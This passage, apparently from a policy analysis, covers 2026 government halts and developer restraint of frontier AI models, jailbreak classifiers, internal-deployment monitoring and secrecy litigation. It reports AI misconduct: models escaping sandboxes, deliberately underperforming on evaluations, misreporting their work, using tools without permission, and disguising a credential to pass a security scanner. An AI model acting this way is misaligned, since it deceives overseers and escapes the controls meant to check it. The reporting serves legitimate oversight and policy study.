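- **June 13–14:** senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington.
- **June 15:** the Commerce Department was due to meet three of them, with further meetings planned at the CIA and with the White House science adviser.
- **June 16:** the first talks ended with the controls still in place.
- **June 26:** the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100, including federal agencies.
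- **June 27:** other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree, as Axios reported.
- **June 30:** Lutnick formally withdrew the controls.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned worldwide.

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if officials were relying on limiting Mythos 5 to selected users to keep it safe, while Fable 5 needed safeguards that would hold against anyone.

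During these weeks, Anthropic presented changes that it thought had resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that the changes weren't good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, and Anthropic made more. This is the clearest sign in the episode that government testing changed a product. The agencies' objections are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the second round of changes closed a real gap or mainly satisfied a cautious reviewer.

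### What ended the suspension

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few replies that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's paraphrase. If it is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that the government had treated as a national security threat. The two views are somewhat in tension, but they are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness.

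The 99% figure covers only one jailbreak technique, and it would not be reassuring on its own against someone who can keep trying. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on other safeguards against repeated attempts, including monitoring for patterns of misuse, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days.

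The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5's users had already complained that its safeguards were too broad. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier but gave no figure for the extra false alarms. Without one, nobody can judge whether the repair justified them, particularly if the blocked technique gave users nothing they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5.

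Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and lend staff to help with the tests.
2. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its repairs for testing, and send them its threat reports before publication.
3. It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
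4. It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Most of these go well beyond the flaw that Amazon found. The law firm Spencer Fane warns in its commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the settlement's terms need careful scrutiny even though the immediate crisis is over.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which may be useful to other companies. The scale's criteria resemble those in the Frontier Model Forum's rating, and the first is how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on that criterion. An official who disagreed would have to name a task that the jailbroken Fable 5 could do and other models couldn't. The two sides never publicly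 debated whether such a task existed.

A severity scale doesn't help if reports of jailbreaks go to the wrong person. In June, a jailbreak was reported during a phone call about something else. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, recommends that the government collect these reports in one place, rate their severity and base the response on the rating, and that CAISI and the NSA meet developers every month.

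### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and nobody reported a jailbreak. OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials since before the Fable 5 shutdown. Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, spoke to Sam Altman on June 24.

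The limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26 with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the government gave feedback. The criteria for approval were unclear. The administration hoped to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

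OpenAI's published results show roughly what worried officials. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the flagship version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy and planned to release it. Officials evidently wanted caution at a lower level of ability, but they did not publish what that level was.

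Altman did not object to the testing, but wrote in a post that teiss quotes, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said that this sort of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

CAISI carried out additional tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company announced the public launch late on July 7 and released the model on July 9. Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official objected to the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The launch came 13 days after the preview, about as long as Altman had told staff to expect, and OpenAI used the time for further testing of its own. Neither the government nor OpenAI reported any changes to the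 model as a result of CAISI's tests.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the problem | Amazon, followed by at least five other companies | Two White House offices, after OpenAI had previewed the model for officials |
| Who saw the evidence | Anthropic, officials and at least one outside expert saw Amazon's report; any NSA findings stayed with the government | Officials saw OpenAI's previews and CAISI's tests; anyone could read OpenAI's own results |
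| Who decided | Lutnick, at Trump's direction; agency heads approved the return | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| How long it took | About a day to halt; 14 days to a partial return and 18 to the end of the controls | 13 days from preview to public launch |
| What ended it | A new classifier, government tests and Anthropic's commitments | CAISI's tests and meetings with officials |

There is no public sign that anyone classified Amazon's report. Anthropic could read it, rerun its tasks on other models and show it to a critic. Nobody outside the government could do any of that with the NSA's check, the suspicion about China or the secret test of Mythos. The Fable 5 case is therefore mostly evidence about withheld findings. If classified findings were decisive, outsiders can't assess them.

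It is unclear whether open evidence would have changed the decision to halt the models. Officials had the main counterargument before the models went offline. Anthropic told them on June 12 that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, but they were not persuaded. A published report might have brought them more advice from people they trusted, or it might only have started the public dispute a day earlier. Nobody can show that the halt was a mistake, either, because there is no way to know what attackers would have done with Fable 5 over those 18 days.

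Politics could explain some of the difference in treatment. In February, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the export controls as further punishment. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough to end the affair, though this would not correct a technical flaw. But the government also restrained OpenAI two weeks later, even though Altman was on much better terms with it. OpenAI was also easier to restrain gently because it had not yet launched its model and was willing to wait.

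In the first case, the law made the halt broader than the evidence required. Officials were worried about hacking, but the power they used restricts access by nationality. It barred a British hospital from using a general-purpose model while, in principle, leaving an American criminal free to use it. A power designed for AI might have let officials disable only the model's cyber functions or order a fix within a week. The 18-day halt is therefore a poor guide to how long a halt based on secret evidence would normally last.

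Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the directive would make companies less open with the government. That hasn't clearly happened. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported their cryptographic findings to officials in the following months. But they could hardly have handled those discoveries alone, and a firm with an embarrassing flaw in its own product might not report it.

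### Whether a voluntary review became a licence

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalizes it for acting without permission. Anthropic was under a literal licence requirement between June 12 and June 30, but OpenAI never was. Critics argue that OpenAI's consent was not entirely free because Anthropic's case had shown the penalty it could face for refusing. The day after the shutdown, one person familiar with the events told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House."

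Some officials' statements support the critics. One official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway in the June order.

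The White House responds that the June order rules out mandatory licensing and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is correct about the order and about GPT-5.6's formal position, but it doesn't address Kessler's point that the penalty comes from a different law. OpenAI said it accepted the limited preview because this was the strongest path to a broad launch within weeks. A company applying for a licence would say much the same, so OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle the matter either.

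Informal licensing is in some ways harder on developers than a real licence. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complains that it has no consistent rules. A real licence normally comes with published criteria and some way to appeal, and it protects its holder. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval for Fable 5, but it lost the model three days after launch. Critics also worry that officials could favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

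Defenders of the system can point out that it affects very few models. In June, officials told Axios that nothing else on the market had passed the bar that Mythos set. In a statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

It is hard to establish how often the government has used its influence since August, partly because the public doesn't know which models the framework covers (Fortune, 2026). VandeHei's December report also doesn't name the rejected and withdrawn models it describes. A developer can also present a delay as its own choice, which would be accurate under the White House's view of GPT-5.6.

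## Releases halted or limited by the developers

Developers also held models back in 2026 on their own judgement. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, two months before the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In November, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models and put off training its next one. In each case, the company gave some public explanation.

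### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. The news site NCT counted more than 40 partner companies at the launch. Anthropic also published a full system card, although most of its readers could not use the model. NCT describes a 244-page card with findings that went well beyond hacking. For example, early versions of the model had escaped secured sandboxes without authorisation and had deliberately scored low on evaluations.

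The rule Anthropic applied is less clear. Its safety policy had formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but apparently none for hacking, so the restriction was probably based on a judgement about this particular model.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of similar underlying ability, with classifiers that intercepted dangerous requests. In effect, the company now limited what the model would answer instead of who could use it. By then the White House had opposed a larger list of partners, so the restriction on access was no longer purely Anthropic's choice.

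### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model in its flagship line, in October, but dropped it after its own researchers raised concerns during testing. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, September 28) that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

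Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model to date. Outsiders can't tell exactly where the bar was, because OpenAI's published thresholds mainly concern dangerous abilities and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on behaviour. The company seems to have compared the model with its predecessor and then made a judgement.

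Jain described the results in words rather than scores. When OpenAI revised its safety policy, it promised to publish its findings under the policy "with each frontier model release", which does not cover a cancelled model. Readers learned much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to some users.

It is unclear whether the public learned of this decision from a leak. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision after the Journal's story appeared, but the story itself included an interview with Jain. The Journal may have found out from someone else and then asked OpenAI for comment, or OpenAI may have offered it the story. In the first case, the public might otherwise have heard nothing until October passed without a launch.

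The Journal's "scrapping" is a more accurate word for the decision than Beaumont's "delay". OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead. On November 17, 50 days later, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next Astra model. Customers therefore waited about seven weeks for a replacement, or less counting from the planned October launch.

### Anthropic's two measures of November 2026

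On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The security improvements were meant to better protect the model's weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

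The essay also announced a pause on general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Existing models stayed on sale. The pause protects the public from malicious customers, while the training delay mainly deals with dangers inside the company. Some headlines treated the two as one measure. The training delay came before there was a model to evaluate, so it can't have been based on a test of that model.

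Both measures were still in force in early December. One will end on a rough date and the other when the filters are good enough, but Amodei's stated reasons include no score that outsiders could use to check whether either standard has been met. The best evidence that Anthropic was serious is how much it gave up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

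### Whether publication caused the restraint

A published finding can directly cause a halt only if it comes out before the decision. That didn't happen in any of these cases, or in two earlier pauses inside OpenAI:

| What the company held back | When it acted | When the public learned why | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | By April 7 | April 7 | Anthropic |
| Staff access to a long-running OpenAI model | Weeks before July 20 | July 20 | OpenAI |
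| Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that lacked new security controls | By August 7 | August 7 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 28 | September 28 | The Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | In November | November 30 | Amodei |

OpenAI's pause in staff access to one of its models is the clearest example of a developer limiting a model without publicity. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which could work on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, it got around a sandbox to post its work on a public site, and in another task it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company cut off access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and restored limited access, all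 before it told the public.

A company might still hold back a model because it expects to publish the results later. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and OpenAI didn't launch GPT-6.1 Astra, since both companies publish system cards. Astra's card would have had to report that OpenAI's new flagship deceived users more than the last one did, which would have been embarrassing and may have affected the decision. Mythos 5's card also included an embarrassing finding, from UK AISI, about how often the model compromised safety research. The severity of the results, or a difference in the companies' standards, seems a better explanation.

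Announcing restraint can also benefit a company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of November 30, while the AI safety community was increasingly critical of the company. But one day's share price is weak evidence of motives, and Anthropic could hardly have counted on the rise when it made the decision.

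OpenAI's written policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

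On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, then in development. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced this conclusion and a pause on internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The policy called for this pause, and OpenAI acted before any outsider could put pressure on it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had also led to pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

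GPT-6 Astra also shipped despite a published finding. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, and in a newer version of that test it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. The system card is dated September 3, about two days after that confirmation and 27 days after the public learned that the model might be Critical.

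OpenAI's policy allowed the release because the company judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In one set of jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring would have to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. The finding changed the terms of the release, but the policy would have required strong safeguards even if OpenAI had kept it private.

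A system card published on launch day comes too late to affect the decision to launch. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning, even though it scored better on alignment. People who read this in the card and thought it a reason to wait could only press OpenAI to withdraw the model or do better next time.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of launching it, after users posted examples of the model flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that the model's behaviour had seemed slightly off to some of its expert testers, but that it launched the update because other tests and users' early reactions looked good. Public criticism led to the withdrawal after a private warning had failed to prevent the launch. However, the critics were customers who could see the problem for themselves, and the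 fault was much easier to demonstrate than a dangerous ability in biology or hacking.

There may well be other cases in which publication stopped a release, or in which a company shelved a model without telling anyone. The known cases of restraint are all ones that became public, so they probably make restraint and openness look more closely connected than they are.

### Danger before release

In January 2025 METR argued that testing a model just before its public release comes too late for some of the worst risks. That timing makes sense for a car, because a car mostly endangers people once customers drive it. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives three ways in which an unreleased model could harm the public:

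- **Theft.** Someone steals the weights and uses the model without any of the developer's safeguards.
- **Misuse by insiders.** Employees use a powerful model for their own ends, and nobody outside the company knows that it exists.
- **Misaligned behaviour.** The model itself pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. This could happen even during training.

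Theft is particularly hard to prevent by halting a release. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, and stop staff from misusing it by cutting off their access, but the weights still exist and a thief can still take them. Delaying training, as Anthropic did in November, addresses theft more directly because there are no weights to steal until training begins.

Developers have had security failures somewhat like model theft. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites a 2023 breach in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. These incidents show that security was imperfect, but they don't show that theft is common, because neither is known to have exposed a model's weights.

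The events of 2026 support METR's third concern much more strongly. OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox while only staff were using it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests with reduced safeguards. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on public sale by the time Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but the safeguards on the public version had no effect on what the test copies did.

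Outside testers have not always seen a model before the company's staff start using it widely. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), one developer said that outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) had come before broad internal use, but implied that some other outside tests had not. Another said that its outside safety tests were finished only after broad internal use.

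Suppose a company finishes a model on January 10, lets its engineers use it from January 20, and plans to give it to trusted partners on April 30. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30 days of access would begin on March 31, after the engineers had used the model for 70 days. The public would read the system card later still. If a bad test result leads the company to cancel the release, the 30 days may never begin and there may be no card, but the engineers can keep using the model.

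This weakens both classified and public testing, because both depend on a release date that the company sets. The order lets a developer ask for an assessment while a model is still in development, but the developer doesn't have to. California's summaries of the risks from internal use help, but they are confidential.

OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra meant that customers would not get the model. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, but the announcement left it unclear whether staff would keep using this one. They would have had good reason to, since it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. AI Frontiers makes the general point that a model that speeds up research is worth more to its developer if competitors can't buy it. A strict test at release would add to the incentive to keep such a model internal, because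 the developer would also avoid the test.

### Why release may still be the best place to intervene

METR wants developers to keep testing models before release. In a footnote, it calls this testing "likely a necessary measure" and accepts that it can prevent many harms from outside users. Release increases the number of people who can misuse a model from perhaps a few thousand employees to many millions of people, most of whom the company knows little about. For jailbreaks and help with weapons, that increase matters more than anything that happens before release.

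Release is a fairly definite event, so a regulator can see that a model has gone on sale and check whether the company filed its report first. Training has no equally obvious moment for a test, because developers produce many intermediate versions and keep changing them. Internal use often starts with a few researchers and grows gradually. To police it, officials would need to put inspectors in the building or largely trust what companies tell them, and companies would object that they were exposing their most valuable secrets before they had a product.

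Developers add that they learn things from real use that they could not have learned from tests. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for moving in small steps and measuring risks before and after deployment. A company that tried to settle every question before letting anyone use a model would probably miss the failures that matter most. It would also leave society less time to adjust to each improvement.

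This argument is sound, but OpenAI's best example of it comes from limited use by its own staff, not from a public release. That use revealed the long-running model's failures, and OpenAI could fix them before any customer had access. The example supports gradual deployment with close monitoring at every stage, which is close to what METR recommends. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to secure the weights before building something more powerful, and to publish how they make these decisions. It doesn't ask them to publish every detail, since it accepts that secrecy sometimes improves security.

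OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If the system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. On December 1 *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a further OpenAI proposal to require every developer to show that its safeguards work before taking its models past an agreed level of ability. OpenAI did not specify that level.

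Public reporting has changed less. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes less than one of its more than 70 pages to internal deployment, and that section appeared only when the model was released. AI Frontiers suggests extending CAISI's voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development, which would not require officials to monitor everything a company does.

Outside evaluators would need a definite starting time, and one of Anthropic's experiments might provide it. In his November 30 essay, Amodei wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. An outside evaluator could do a fair amount of testing in that time if Anthropic told it when the 14 days began.

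## Who can check a decision based on secret evidence

When a developer holds back its own model, customers and reporters can ask why, and the company is free to answer. Officials who restrict a model because of a classified test often can't legally explain themselves in public. Other institutions can still check the decision, but they see different parts of the evidence and have different powers:

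| Who checks | What they can see of a classified evaluation | What they can change | What a published evaluation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | What the government submits in a case, sometimes in private | They can overturn an order or release records, but only if someone sues | Both sides can argue about the evidence |
| Congress | Briefings and documents for a few committees | Laws, budgets and appointments | Every member can read it |
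| Inspectors general and the GAO | Most of an agency's records for inspectors general, less for the GAO | Nothing directly, since they only recommend | They can publish a full audit |
| People who request records | Usually only a list of what the agency withheld | Nothing directly | They don't need to ask |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job shows them | They can alert an inspector general or a committee | They can show outsiders what is wrong with it |
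| Foreign governments | What Washington shares | Sales in their own countries | They can try to repeat the test |
| The press | Leaks and official briefings | Nothing directly | Reporters can ask experts to check it |

### The NSA director's double role

The director of the NSA sets the threshold for covered models. As Fortune and others read the June order, the director also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects to one official holding both powers.

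Suppose the threshold is 50% on the NSA's benchmark and a model scores 52%. A director who wanted to spare the developer a delay could raise the threshold to 55%. If the model scored 48% and the director distrusted its developer, he or she could lower the threshold instead. Outsiders wouldn't notice either change, because they never knew the threshold. The director might not even have a bad motive, since anyone who has already seen the scores will be inclined to set the threshold where the results look sensible. The NSA also has an incentive to designate models as covered, since doing so can give the agency early access to a very good hacking tool.

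There are fair reasons for the arrangement. The NSA has much of the government's hacking expertise, the threshold has to move as models improve, and the director must consult several other officials. Designation alone doesn't forbid a release. Ordinary regulators also write and apply their own rules, and in 1975 the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to both investigate a doctor and judge the case. But regulators normally publish their rules, and people can challenge their decisions in court, so the secrecy is a bigger problem than the double role. Cleared outside assessors could help with both problems. An easier precaution would be for the director to set the threshold in writing before each test and give a dated copy to the NSA's inspector general.

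### What judges will examine

Judges can read classified evidence in private. In 1974, Congress gave them that power for freedom-of-information cases, after the Supreme Court had ruled that they lacked it. But judges seldom reject an official's prediction that disclosure would harm national security. They have no expertise in the subject, and the other side can't argue about evidence it hasn't seen.

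A 1953 case shows the danger of accepting a secrecy claim without checking the evidence. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber wanted the accident report for their lawsuit, but the Supreme Court accepted the government's claim of secrecy without reading the report. When the families obtained it about half a century later, it described negligence and contained very little about the secret equipment on board.

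Export controls, which the government used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are especially hard to challenge. Companies usually challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge review whether the evidence supports it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from that review. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington applied the exemption in a case brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had blacklisted over alleged forced labour. The company could argue only that the department had clearly exceeded its powers, and it failed to get the listing suspended.

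The phone maker Xiaomi did much better in court in 2021, after the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company under a different law. The judge could examine the Pentagon's reasons, which included an award to Xiaomi's founder, and blocked the listing after finding them weak. Officials cited national security in both cases, but only Xiaomi's judge could weigh their evidence.

In June, Anthropic probably couldn't have asked a judge to decide whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the halt. It could have argued that a chatbot's reply isn't an export, or that the government had denied it due process. A 2014 ruling would have supported the due process argument. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but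 not the classified evidence. By that standard, Anthropic had a fairly good claim to a written account of the government's unclassified reasons.

No court appears to have reached these questions. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites a complaint that the company Legion LegalTech filed against the government on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and judges often dismiss a case once there is nothing left to undo.

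### The lawsuit over the framework

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* is the best test so far of what outsiders can force the government to reveal. The case concerns the framework for reviewing models, not the evaluation of any particular model.

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for records of the framework's text, participants and legal basis (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It also asked for similar records about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and wanted all the records within 20 business days. The cyber director's office replied that it would need longer because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the export-control bureau didn't answer the request for faster handling, and the science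 office asked the group to send its request again by another route.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and said it wanted only unclassified records. It asked the court to order their release by September 30, because developers bring out new models so often that information about the review is outdated within weeks.

Two weeks later, the science office released 132 pages. Marcus found them almost entirely redacted, though they confirmed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15, in a joint filing with the government, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records.

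On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published on November 2, reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did have to supply a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index:

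- **The framework itself**, seven pages dated July 31. The government cites Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (information that another law protects) and Exemption 5 (internal advice and privileged communications).
- **A seven-page draft executive order** dated May 24, which the government treats as the record of the programme's legal authority. It cites Exemption 5.
- **28 messages to AI companies**, dated June 25 to September 17, which identify trusted partners. It cites Exemptions 1 and 3, and Exemption 4 (confidential business information).

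An official told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with Exemption 1. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified the document later. The government's letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches neither of the usual standards, which are "serious damage" for Secret information and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A judge might well ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level. The government also sent the 28 messages to companies, where most staff have no clearance. It may have written only to people with clearances, but it would have to show that.

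The other grounds vary in strength. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects warnings and defensive measures that companies share with officials. It isn't obvious why that would cover rules the government wrote itself. Exemption 5 suits the draft order, which involved legal advice, but suits the framework less well because it is a finished policy that officials have discussed with companies that have their own interests at stake. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat a department's correspondence with Indian tribes as internal for much the same reason.

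The partners' names probably have the strongest case for secrecy. According to the index, officials derived them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and a developer could lose business if rivals saw its list.

The index shows that the framework is short. The first message about partners is dated June 25, one day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The only record they produced on legal authority is a draft that predates the order. The index lists no record of the terms for joining Gold Eagle.

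Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by November 6, and the refusal was apparently still in force in early December. The judge could ask for more detailed explanations, read all 60 pages in private, or order the government to release some parts. The government says it can't separate any releasable parts from the rest. It seems unlikely that every sentence of a framework developers are supposed to follow must stay secret, but a judge would have to read it to know.

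Even a win might come too late to be much use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog of requests in fiscal 2025 and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. Protect Democracy's lawsuit led to a refusal in 84 days, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during that time. Requests about export controls face a further obstacle because the 2018 Act has its own secrecy provision. FOIA Advisor (2026) lists a recent ruling that rejected one requester's interpretation of that provision.

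### Congress

Five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials on August 3 in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). The questions included what standards officials apply, what law lets them demand changes to a model, whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It isn't clear whether they got one.

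Three of the open letter's signatories, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly and Mark Warner, sit on the Senate intelligence committee, and Warner is its vice-chairman. They can question the NSA about classified work in closed sessions. The letter suggests that they hadn't learned the rules that way, though they may also have wanted the answers on the public record.

The intelligence committees can demand briefings, cut a programme's budget or change the law. But their members can't tell the public what they learned, and most of their colleagues have to vote without knowing it. The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records shows how this kind of oversight can fail. From 2006, judges on a secret surveillance court repeatedly approved the programme after hearing only from the government. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about it, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how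 officials were interpreting the law, but he couldn't tell them what that interpretation was.

After the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the existence of the agency's bulk phone records programme in 2013, a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress then ended it.

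In 2009 the secret surveillance court found that the NSA was breaking the court's rules and temporarily tightened its control over searches. But no one appeared before the judges to argue that the programme itself was unlawful. Secret oversight of AI testing could have the same weakness. A committee might well discover that the NSA had ignored its own threshold, but it would be less likely to discover that the benchmark was a poor measure of danger, because the outside experts who could explain why would never have seen it.

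Congress also has some influence over Gold Eagle, because companies that share information through it rely on legal protections that Congress has to keep renewing. These were due to lapse on September 30, and an official had admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Protect Democracy argued that members needed to see how the clearinghouse worked before voting. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies similarly said that lawmakers needed to see the full framework while writing their own rules for frontier models.

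### Inspectors general, the GAO and insiders

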